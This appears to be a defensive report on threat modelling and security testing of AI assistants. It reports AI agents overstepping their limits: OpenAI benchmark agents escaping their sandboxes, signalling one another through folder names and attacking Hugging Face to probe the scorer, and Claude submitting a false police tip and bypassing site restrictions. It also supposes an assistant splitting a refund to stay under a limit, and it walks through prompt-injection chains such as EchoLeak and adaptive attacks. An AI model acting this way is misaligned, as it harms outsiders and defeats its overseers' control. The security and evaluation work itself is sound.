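Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their e-mail and their company's documents. Security researchers at Aim Labs found that a single e-mail from an outsider could make it leak confidential data. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). It was a "zero-click" vulnerability, so the victim did not have to open the e-mail or follow a link. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and the findings were published on 11 June.

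Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, analyse the attack as a chain in which several defences failed one after another.

| Step | Boundary crossed | Defence that failed |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider e-mails an employee | From the internet into a mailbox that Copilot searches | A classifier meant to recognise injected instructions |
| The employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieves the e-mail along with internal documents | From an outsider's text into a prompt that holds confidential data | Permission checks, which covered only what the employee may read |
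| The model follows the e-mail and puts confidential data into a web address in its answer | From the prompt into the answer | A filter that removes links to outside sites but missed one way of writing them |
| The employee's program loads an image from that address | From the answer out to the network | A list of approved sites, which included a Microsoft service that passed the request on |

The permission checks worked as intended, because the employee was entitled to see the data. But the sender was not, and the sender's text controlled what happened to the data. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the researchers identify this as the fault, saying that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. The other three defences were designed to detect particular forms of attack, such as suspicious wording or a familiar type of link. An attacker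 could get past each one by using a form its designers had not expected.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. That is an advantage of a hosted service, but it leaves customers little to inspect. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the advisory calls the flaw "AI command injection" and rates it critical. That description identifies the type of weakness but not which steps Microsoft blocked. Blocking only the last step would stop this chain, but an attacker who found another way to get data out could reuse the first three. Customers should therefore keep the threat in their threat models after the patch.

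An analyst could have found this threat without knowing about EchoLeak. It would come under information disclosure, on the flow from the assistant's answer to the employee's screen. The entry might read: "Text from an outside sender makes the assistant put confidential data into something the screen loads automatically." The program that displays the answer needs its own place on the diagram because it also contacts other servers. Designers tend to leave it out and draw an arrow straight from the assistant to a person, which makes the threat easy to miss. A second entry, under tampering, would cover the mailbox, because it is a retrieval store to which anyone can add text.

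A catalogue would have helped less in March 2025. Microsoft was still working on the patch, so a firm assessing Copilot then would have found no public record of the flaw.

### Permissions, memory, tools and other agents

#### Excessive permissions

The damage an injected instruction can do depends on what the assistant is permitted to do. Teams often give it more permissions than it needs because they reuse existing components. The retailer's refund tool might come from a general payments library that can also change a customer's bank details. The tool's account on the order system might be able to read every order when a reply needs only one. The retailer can fix the first problem with little effort by removing the function that changes bank details. Having a person approve every refund would also limit the damage, but would defeat much of the assistant's purpose.

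According to the security company Aikido, OWASP recommends "least agency", which means giving agents only as much autonomy as they need for safe, bounded tasks. Aikido also points out that agents combine tools while they run. A reviewer who approves each tool separately may therefore miss a dangerous pair, such as a tool that searches all orders and another that sends e-mail.

#### Poisoned memory and retrieval stores

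Some assistants save notes from one conversation and add them to the prompt in later ones. An attacker who gets a single false note into this memory can affect later conversations, which may involve other customers or staff with wider permissions. As with mislabelled fraud cases, the damage may appear weeks after the attack. It is easier to repair, though, because the retailer can read and delete a note but can't delete what a model learned from one mislabelled case. To find the false note, the retailer needs a record of which conversation produced each one.

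Retrieval stores have a similar weakness. The search step usually turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selects the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. An attacker can write a passage that resembles a common question. One altered help article about late deliveries could enter thousands of prompts, so the retailer should check edits to its most frequently retrieved articles most carefully.

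#### Untrusted tool servers

Agents often reach their tools through servers that other companies run. These connections commonly use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The server sends a description of each tool, which the model uses to decide when and how to call it. Whoever runs the server can therefore put instructions into the prompt before the agent has used any tool. They can also change a description after the firm has reviewed it, return hostile text when the agent calls a tool, or keep the data the agent sends.

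The diagram should show a tool server as an outside party with its own trust boundary. The firm should keep a copy of the tool descriptions it reviewed so it can detect later changes.

#### Messages between agents

Suppose the retailer divided its assistant into one agent that reads e-mails and another that requests refunds. The refund agent would receive only the first agent's summary of each e-mail, but an injected instruction could survive in that summary. A message between agents is model output, so it deserves no more trust than the text it was generated from. The retailer also needs a way to verify which agent sent each message, or anything else with access to the channel could pose as the e-mail agent.

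### The current OWASP lists

OWASP publishes two top-ten lists that cover these weaknesses. It released the latest edition of its list for language-model applications on 4 August 2026, according to the trade publication SC Media. OWASP (2025) released the list for agents, the first of its kind, in December 2025 and labelled it "2026".

| No. | Language-model applications | Agent applications |
|---|---|---|
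| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
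| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

The retailer's threat model misses at least two entries in the left-hand column. The assistant might promise a customer a refund policy that does not exist, which is misinformation. It might also produce text that runs as code when a member of staff opens the log in a browser, which is improper output handling. The right-hand column adds the risk that staff may stop checking refunds after seeing the assistant get a hundred of them right.

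The ranks are not reliable estimates of likelihood. The security company Citadelo reports that incident data made up 25% of the weighting in the 2026 list for language-model applications, and a community vote made up more. The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that prompt injection, the top-ranked risk, has relatively few recorded cases. Attacks may be rare, or they may be under-recorded, because these databases mainly record flaws in products and a shop whose own assistant paid a false refund would have little reason to report it.

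The same edition moved excessive agency from sixth place to third. According to Citadelo, the edition also advises designers to assume that someone will fool the model, because nobody can fully prevent prompt injection.

### When the system's own agents cause the harm

The last entry on the agent list, rogue agents, does not require an outside attacker. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets, although nobody had instructed them to.

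#### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a known software vulnerability. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in its own *sandbox*, a closed computing environment with no direct internet access. Agents could install software through Artifactory, an internal service that fetches packages from outside and keeps copies.

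Some of the tasks were impossible because the vulnerability could not be exploited in the way the task required. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among them. When agents could not solve a task, many looked for a way to cheat.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered each other through Artifactory and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, although their written reasoning showed they recognised it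 was outside their task. According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's data sets and downloaded four private code repositories.

Several assumptions about isolation failed:

- **No direct internet access meant no internet access.** The sandboxes could not contact outside sites, but Artifactory could. Agents exploited flaws in it to send requests on their behalf.
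- **Separate sandboxes kept the agents apart.** All of them used the same Artifactory service, which was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. An agent that could install packages could also create folders, and the agents wrote messages in the folder names.
- **Closing a known route solved the problem.** After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI removed a shared credential and blocked the vulnerable paths. It resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had internet access and a message board again, by different methods.
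- **Strange behaviour in a security test was part of the test.** On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call team advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says some tests needed software packages. Both could be right, since a fixed, read-only set of packages might have met that need without giving agents a place to write or a route outside.

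The agents' goal was also hard to predict. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's account emphasises the search for solutions. The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained their answers legitimately, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. An analyst might reasonably have concluded that an agent had nothing to gain from the attack, so it is safer to assess what an agent could reach if it tried.

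METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, and relied heavily on AI tools that the investigators describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

Most firms face a much lower risk of an incident like this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. An internal model trained to be very persistent did most of the rest. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the instructions and software surrounding its commercial models could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

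Still, the retailer could see a mild version of the same behaviour. Suppose it told the assistant to resolve every complaint, and it owed a customer £300. The assistant might request two refunds of £150, each within the limit. No attacker would be involved, and every component would accept the requests. The retailer should therefore list "the assistant works around a limit to finish its task" as a separate threat.

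#### Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported unintended actions by its Claude models during tests and internal use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. On 18 July, the model submitted a tip claiming to remember seeing someone near the scene. The police system marked it as spam, and nobody investigated it.

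The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic had relied on a list of forbidden actions to cover everything harmful, and the model had to decide whether a false tip was "destructive". A list of permitted actions, enforced by software outside the model, would have been safer. For this task, it could have let the model read pages but not submit anything.

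In other cases, Claude exploited software flaws on outside servers and bypassed restrictions to reach data that a site charged for. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

A firm can't rely on a model to detect that a test has reached the real world. When Anthropic assessed earlier incidents from its cybersecurity tests, it found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The test environment can also be set up incorrectly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

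These incidents expose a gap in the draft security standard prEN 18282, whose "malicious third parties" would not include a firm's own agents. The wider definition of risk in ISO/IEC 42001 does cover them. Both incidents harmed outsiders, whom clause 6.1.2 also covers. A firm should therefore include its own agents in its threat model as possible sources of threats, even those it runs only for testing.

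### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The company says they had spent months getting into its systems (Slashdot, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool*, 2026). *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) traces the theft through a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and then an internal AI tool. The thieves had also compromised an employee's computer (Betz, *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*, 2026).

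Of these steps, only hijacking the AI tool needed AI. The others (fake interviews, tampered software and compromised computers) are familiar methods. A firm with an excellent threat model of its AI could still lose money through an employee's laptop, so its AI analysis has to connect to its ordinary security analysis.

The hijacked tool still deserves its own entry. An attacker who controls an employee's computer can use the firm's internal assistant, which firms often treat as safe because only employees can use it. The assistant may also have broader access than any one employee, or may search in minutes through systems that an intruder would need weeks to explore.

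Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. An AI tool may have its own credentials, which would keep working after a firm cancelled the employee's. If the retailer gave its fraud team an assistant that could look up cases and change labels, it should record which credentials the assistant has and who can cancel them.

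## How is an AI system tested for these weaknesses?

The retailer's threat model includes an e-mail with a hidden instruction that makes the support assistant request a refund. A tester has to send such e-mails to a running copy of the system to find out how often this would work. The copy should use the same model version, instructions and tools as the live assistant, but have invented customers and no way to move real money.

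### Turning a threat into a test

An entry in a threat model is usually too vague to test. For example, the entry "A hostile e-mail triggers a refund" does not specify how many e-mails the attacker may send, what the attacker knows about the defences, or whether a request that the refund service rejects counts as a success. Two testers who settled these points differently would not get the comparable results that clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The tester should therefore write down five things before starting.

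| Part of the test | The retailer's choice |
|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain a refund for an order that does not qualify for one |
| Attacker's access | An e-mail account and a general knowledge of the defences; the attacker sees replies and whether money arrives, but not the prompt |
| Budget | 200 different e-mails, each sent once |
| Success criterion | The log shows that the assistant requested the refund |
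| Stopping rule | Send all 200, whatever happens to the early ones |

Microsoft has a red team, a group that attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team describes each attack by the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The paper recommends starting from the impact and working backwards, because a tester who starts from a clever technique may find something that harms nobody. The actor need not be hostile. An angry customer who demands a refund three times might get one from a retailer's AI system without any trick, and the retailer would lose as much money as it would to an attacker.

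Testers need to take the most care in defining what counts as a successful attack. They should look at the assistant's actions rather than its wording, because it might write "I have refunded you" without requesting anything, or request a refund while its reply refuses one. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the model called the intended tool with almost exactly the intended details, and gave partial marks for near misses, such as the right tool with the wrong details. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes a starter kit that Singapore launched in October, which likewise covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes.

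The retailer could also record whether the refund service accepted each request. If the assistant requests three improper refunds and the service rejects all three, the model is vulnerable, but the system as a whole prevented the refunds.

Testers often use another language model to judge the results. This saves time, but the judge can make mistakes, and the same attack can work on it too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such judges can be unreliable, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. When the test is whether the system issued a refund, checking the log entry costs less and is safer than using a model as the judge.

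When to stop testing depends on the purpose. A tester who only wants to know whether an attack is possible can stop at the first success. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the search ended when an attack worked or when attempts, time or money ran out. But a tester who wants to measure how often attacks succeed has to fix the number of attempts beforehand. Otherwise, one tester might stop at a success on the fifth e-mail and report 20%, while another might give up after 50 failures and report zero for the same assistant.

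The test should include ordinary e-mails too. An assistant that refused every refund would resist every attack, and it would also be useless.

### What different tests can find

Conventional scanning looks for known software faults, such as outdated components, exposed passwords and bad configurations, and AI systems have many of these. Microsoft's red team found a video-processing application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media component. An attacker could have uploaded a malicious video file that made the service contact internal systems. The weakness was not in the model, and a routine scan for old versions could have caught it. But scanning would not reveal that the retailer's assistant follows instructions in e-mails.

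A fixed attack suite is a list of attacks run unchanged in every test. AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents that use tools, is a well-known example. Fixed suites take few resources to run and are repeatable, so they work well for comparing one model version with the next. Passing one is weak evidence of security, because developers can train a model or tune a filter against published attacks. Kurakin and colleagues report that by mid-2025 fixed attacks no longer succeeded on leading models.

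In an adapted attack, the tester studies the defence, observes how the system responds and changes the attack accordingly. This is closer to what a determined fraudster would do, and it can find weaknesses specific to one system. It costs more, and the result depends on the tester's skill and budget, so the specification should state both. *AttriGuard* (2026), for example, gives its attacker a description of the defence, some feedback on what the defence blocked, and 200 full runs per test case, but no access to the model's internal state.

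Red teaming is broader. People, AI models or both pursue a goal through whatever part of the system seems weakest, and may combine several weaknesses. In one of Microsoft's operations, the team used injected instructions to learn the names of internal functions, then had the application write and run a script that took private user data. Testing each component separately would probably have missed this attack. But red teaming can't show that the team tried everything, and a list of successful attacks doesn't give a failure rate.

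Microsoft's review covers more than 80 operations on over 100 products, up to October 2024. The team found that simple, hand-written attacks often worked as well as attacks calculated from a model's weights, and sometimes better. For example, a model that usually refused harmful requests in typed text often complied when the same kind of request was written on an image. A text-only test would miss this attack if the retailer left image input switched on.

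The review also distinguishes red teaming, which can look for new harms in a particular setting, from benchmarking, which compares models on harms already defined. Automation helped Microsoft's team try many more variations and estimate how often a failure occurs, but people still had to decide which risks mattered and judge output in specialised fields such as medicine. Bullwinkel and colleagues were reviewing their own employer's products and gave no overall failure rates, so the review is better evidence on how to test than on how secure the products are.

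*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the tendency to treat red teaming as a cure for everything and describes it as only a small part of a more complete set of tools. For the retailer, that probably means scanning continuously, running a fixed test suite after every change, and paying for adapted attacks and red teaming before a release or a major change.

### How defences fare when attackers adapt

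Testing a defence only with fixed attacks can be misleading. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published tests of 12 existing defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safeguards). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but under adapted attacks the rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences.

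Two of the defences change the prompt to emphasise what the user wants. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against them, but an adapted search raised the rates above 95%. The search also raised the attack success rate from 2% to 96% against a third defence, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions. PIGuard, a separate classifier that screens text for injections, did somewhat better than similar filters, but the search still succeeded in 71% of cases.

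The attacker's knowledge of the defence also affected the results. A defence called MELON runs a task twice, the second time with a different request, and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. The search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. A firm that assumes its attackers know nothing about its defence may therefore get too favourable a test result, especially if the defence has been published.

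The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. The participants collectively succeeded on every case in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69% of them. This compares a crowd with one program, so it doesn't show that a single human tester would do better.

A 95% rate after a search means that the search found a working attack in 95% of cases. It could try many versions in each case, so the rate isn't the share of hostile e-mails that would work. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and did not study how much effort each defence takes to break. This is the right way to test whether a defence is sound, but a fraudster hoping for £200 will spend less. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the practical aim of security as making an attack cost more than it is worth. The retailer should start with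 simple attacks, then give the adapted attack a budget somewhat above what a real fraudster would find worthwhile.

#### Results from 2026

Later work mostly supports the finding, though it suggests that some types of defence work better than others. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with a form of adapted attack that needs few resources. In one setting, PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. With the 71% above, that makes three very different results for the same defence, although the two studies used different models and attacks. Some defences that restrict the system around the model did provide protection.

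*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences against more than 20,000 adapted attacks designed to make a model reveal secrets. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The retailer's refund service could work similarly, by checking each refund against its own records. But known secrets are easier for a filter to detect than any customer's private data.

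*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that it is too early to trust defences outside the model, because their developers have again tested them mainly on fixed attacks. The retailer should therefore also have someone try to get around the refund service's checks.

In November, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that less than 1% of attacks reused from a public red-teaming competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a harder test with 100 invented scenarios. In each, 16 AI agents worked together to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. Most of these tool calls were harmless in themselves, so a model couldn't pass just by refusing dangerous calls.

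The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87 of the 100 scenarios, but withstood all 320 in only 66. When the attackers were weaker Gemini models, Argon resisted all or nearly all of the attacks over 150 attempts. A firm that tested it only with a weaker attacker could have concluded that the problem was solved.

The researchers had switched off the additional protections Google puts around its models, so a finished product should resist attacks better. They also ran a smaller test against an older Gemini model with those protections on. Their attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, and an existing open-source attack succeeded in 2.

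### How to read an attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, caution that a rate from one session may not be reproducible, and recommend measuring it over several sessions. They add that attempts unrelated to the system's purpose can distort the rate. A thousand failed attempts to get bomb-making instructions from the retailer's assistant would lower the rate without testing how the assistant handles refunds.

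Suppose 3 of the tester's 200 e-mails make the assistant request an improper refund, a measured rate of 1.5%. With so few successful attacks, chance has a large effect, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. Roughly, a true rate anywhere in that range could plausibly have produced three successes. The retailer should report the interval with the rate, because a rise to 2.5% next year might be due to chance.

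A low rate can still be serious if attackers can try again. If every attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A fraudster who sends 100 e-mails, each with a 1.5% chance of success, has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.985^100). Using the two ends of the confidence interval gives 26% and 99%, so the retailer can be fairly sure that a persistent fraudster has a real chance of success but can't estimate that chance precisely.

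An attack may still work even if it never succeeds in testing. If its true success rate were 1%, a tester would see no successes in 300 independent attempts about 5% of the time. So 300 attempts without a success are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten attempts without a success are consistent with a rate of up to about 26%. For larger numbers of attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit, so supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

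#### Why attempts are not independent

All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security company Gray Swan that can be checked against the formula.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
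| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success here, probably because the cases vary in difficulty. Some attacks succeed within a few attempts, but others almost always fail, so repeating them adds little.

Learning by the attackers has the opposite effect. In the Google DeepMind test, Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in 87 of 100 scenarios. If the attackers' chance of success per attempt had then stayed the same, Argon would have resisted all 320 attempts in about 74 scenarios, but it did so in only 66. With so few scenarios, some of the difference may be luck. The evidence of learning was clearer when the attacking agents could save successful methods and reuse them in later scenarios. The share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 attempts then fell from 35% to 5%.

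A tester should also report results for each e-mail separately, because one e-mail may succeed far more often than the overall rate suggests. Suppose the retailer's tester had sent 20 different e-mails ten times each, and all three successes came from the same one. The overall rate would still be 1.5%, but that e-mail would have worked 3 times out of 10. At that rate, a fraudster who sent it ten times would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester should repeat any successful e-mail many more times to get a better estimate of its success rate.

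### What the standards cover

Clause 11 of prEN 18282, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity from CEN and CENELEC, covers verification and testing. It groups tests by the weakness they are designed to find and has separate headings for when to test and what result is acceptable. The right-hand column below suggests how the retailer might apply the main headings.

| Subclause | Subject | Possible use at the retailer |
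|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | Life-cycle triggers | Run short checks after each monthly retraining, and the full tests when the supplier changes the model or a developer adds a tool |
| 11.4 | Poisoning resistance | Train a spare copy of the fraud classifier with 40 mislabelled cases and count how many known frauds it misses |
| 11.5 | Adversarial testing | Reword known frauds as a customer could, and count how many the classifier accepts |
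| 11.5.4 | Attacker-knowledge assumptions | Repeat the rewording test with a tester who knows which details the classifier uses |
| 11.6 | Confidentiality | Test whether the classifier's scores reveal who was in the training data |
| 11.8 | Composite and red-team testing | Try to obtain a refund by any route, including help articles and staff accounts |
| 11.9 | Acceptance criteria | Decide before the test which results would stop a release |

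Two further subclauses cover the types of testing and the tests that exploit the model or algorithm itself. The whole clause is less than four pages long, so a firm will have to work out most details of its own tests.

The definitions in prEN 18282 affect what a tester looks for. The draft limits an "adversarial example" to a small change from a typical input but sets no such limit on "model evasion". The retailer should therefore test for evasion, including complete rewrites. The draft also excludes conventional cybersecurity, so a firm that followed clause 11 perfectly could still miss a flaw such as the outdated FFmpeg component.

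ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* groups techniques by how much the attacker knows, including a group that needs no knowledge of the model. It also covers test adequacy, meaning how to judge whether a set of tests is thorough enough.

An acceptance criterion should state the number and type of attempts as well as the result, because "no successful attacks" is easy to achieve if the test is only ten weak e-mails. The retailer could require that no improper refund gets past the refund service in 300 attempts, including adapted ones. It should agree this criterion before anyone sees the results, because a team with a launch date will be tempted to accept 1.5%.

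#### ISO/IEC work on testing

ISO and IEC are writing a separate series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies the organisations' existing software testing standards to AI systems. It bases the choice of tests on a system's risks, so a firm can start from its threat model. An annex gives an example risk assessment.

The part on red teaming, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, is less advanced. A standards catalogue lists it as a new project registered on 15 April 2025. Its planned scope includes choosing objectives, planning and running an exercise, and reporting the findings. According to BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, Part 8 will cover the assessment of generative AI that takes and produces text, and its methods will include red teaming. Singapore announced the proposal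 on 20 April 2026 (Indiplomacy, 2026). A firm that wants a red-teaming exercise now will have to agree the method with its testers.

Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a new programme to accredit outside firms that test AI, which may make it easier to choose testers. Methods for testing agents remain unsettled. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members of an international network of government AI institutes were still discussing open questions about agents when the network completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July.

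### What a clean result leaves open

Even if the retailer's assistant passes every test, the result applies only to the model version tested, which the supplier may replace at any time. Versions can differ widely in how well they resist attacks. Against the strongest attacker in the Google DeepMind test, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 3% of scenarios over 150 attempts, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 31% and Gemini 4 Argon in 87%. Security improved with each of these updates, but it could also get worse. Three openly available models resisted in only 1% to 5% of scenarios, so a retailer that switched to one of them to save money would have to repeat the tests.

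The retailer should ask the supplier for a fixed model version, or at least for notice of changes. It can also run the same small set of tests every day. The results would be poor evidence of security, but a sudden change in them would suggest that the supplier had changed something.

A test result can go out of date even if the system stays the same, because attackers get better tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted attacks in 79% of scenarios when the attacker was Gemini 3.6 Flash, but in 31% when it was Gemini 4 Argon. The retailer should give each result an expiry date, perhaps a year at most.

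A clean result also doesn't extend to tools or settings that the tester left out. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports an example from the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the retailer later lets its assistant change delivery addresses, it can learn very little from the earlier refund tests about that tool, or about what an attacker could do by combining address changes with refunds.

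A model is harder to assess if it behaves differently when someone is testing it. Test e-mails often have giveaways, such as invented names, empty order histories or the same odd request many times in a row. A model that notices these cues may be more careful than it would be with real customers. A model can also mistake a real setting for a test, as Claude did when it misread evidence that it was on the real internet during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

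The retailer can make its tests more realistic by basing them on old customer e-mails with personal details replaced, and by giving the invented customers plausible order histories. It can then compare how often the assistant requests refunds for ordinary e-mails in the test and in live use. A large difference would mean the test is a poor guide. Similar figures would be reassuring, but they wouldn't prove that the assistant handles hostile e-mails the same way in both settings.

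The refund service is easier to test because its checks don't depend on the model. A tester can send it improper requests directly, such as a request to refund someone else's order or to refund the same order twice. If the checks are ordinary code, the same request against the same records should get the same answer each time, even if the language model is replaced.

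## How are findings ranked?

Tests give the retailer more findings than it can work on at once. Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to decide which risks to treat first, using a process that gives comparable results when repeated. A label such as "high" is not enough for that, so the retailer should record each finding's inputs, the source and date of each input, and the rule that turns them into a priority. A second assessor who disagrees can then see which input is in dispute.

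Two findings show how much the ranking method matters. In the refund attack, a hostile e-mail made the assistant request an improper refund in 1.5% of tests. If fraudsters send 1,000 such e-mails a month and the refund service pays every request, the retailer will pay about 15 improper refunds a month, worth up to £3,000 in total.

The other finding concerns a planned version of the assistant that can search all orders. Suppose the retailer expects 200 hostile e-mails a month, and one in 1,000 makes the assistant reveal another customer's address. That is about one disclosure every five months. If each costs £5,000 in investigation and compensation, the average loss is £1,000 a month.

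### Likelihood-and-impact matrices

An assessor using a matrix rates each finding's likelihood and impact separately, often as low, medium or high, and looks up the priority for that combination. Matrices are quick to use and easy for managers to read, but no standard version exists.

Microsoft gives an example for machine learning, which it suggests firms replace with their own.

| Rating | Attacks with this likelihood and exploitability | Attacks with this impact |
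|---|---|---|
| High | Evasion, extraction | Poisoning, inversion |
| Medium | Inversion, inference | Evasion, inference |
| Low | Poisoning | Extraction |

The example omits prompt injection and does not define its ratings. Microsoft also suggests severity levels for AI models, but they overlap. A model trained on sensitive personal data appears under both "critical" and "high", so two assessors could follow the guidance correctly and rate the retailer's fraud classifier differently. Microsoft describes impact in terms of effects on the organisation, so a firm following ISO/IEC 42001 would also have to assess effects on other people.

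Written thresholds remove much of the disagreement. The retailer might use these:

| Rating | Likelihood | Impact of one success |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than one success a year | Under £1,000, with no harm to outsiders |
| Medium | 1 to 12 successes a year | £1,000 to £10,000, or harm to an outsider that money can repair |
| High | More than 12 successes a year | Over £10,000, or lasting harm to an outsider |

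The refund attack has a high likelihood (180 successes a year) and a low impact. The address disclosure is medium on both, at least for a typical customer. Many risk matrices would give both findings a medium priority.

Wide categories also hide large differences. The refund attack costs up to £36,000 a year, but a flaw that cost £5 thirteen times a year would get the same ratings. Some firms number the levels 1 to 3 and multiply them, which gives 3 for the refund attack and 4 for the disclosure. The disclosure then ranks first despite its smaller average loss, because a high likelihood counts as only three times a low one.

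*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow et al., 2025) multiplies likelihood by impact, then adjusts the result for context, governance, technical exposure, deployment and residual risk. These adjustments may capture factors that a matrix misses, but each is another judgement that assessors have to agree on.

### DREAD

DREAD is an older method from Microsoft. The assessor scores a threat from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then averages the five scores. Microsoft had stopped using it by 2008 because the ratings were inconsistent, and no one maintains a current version.

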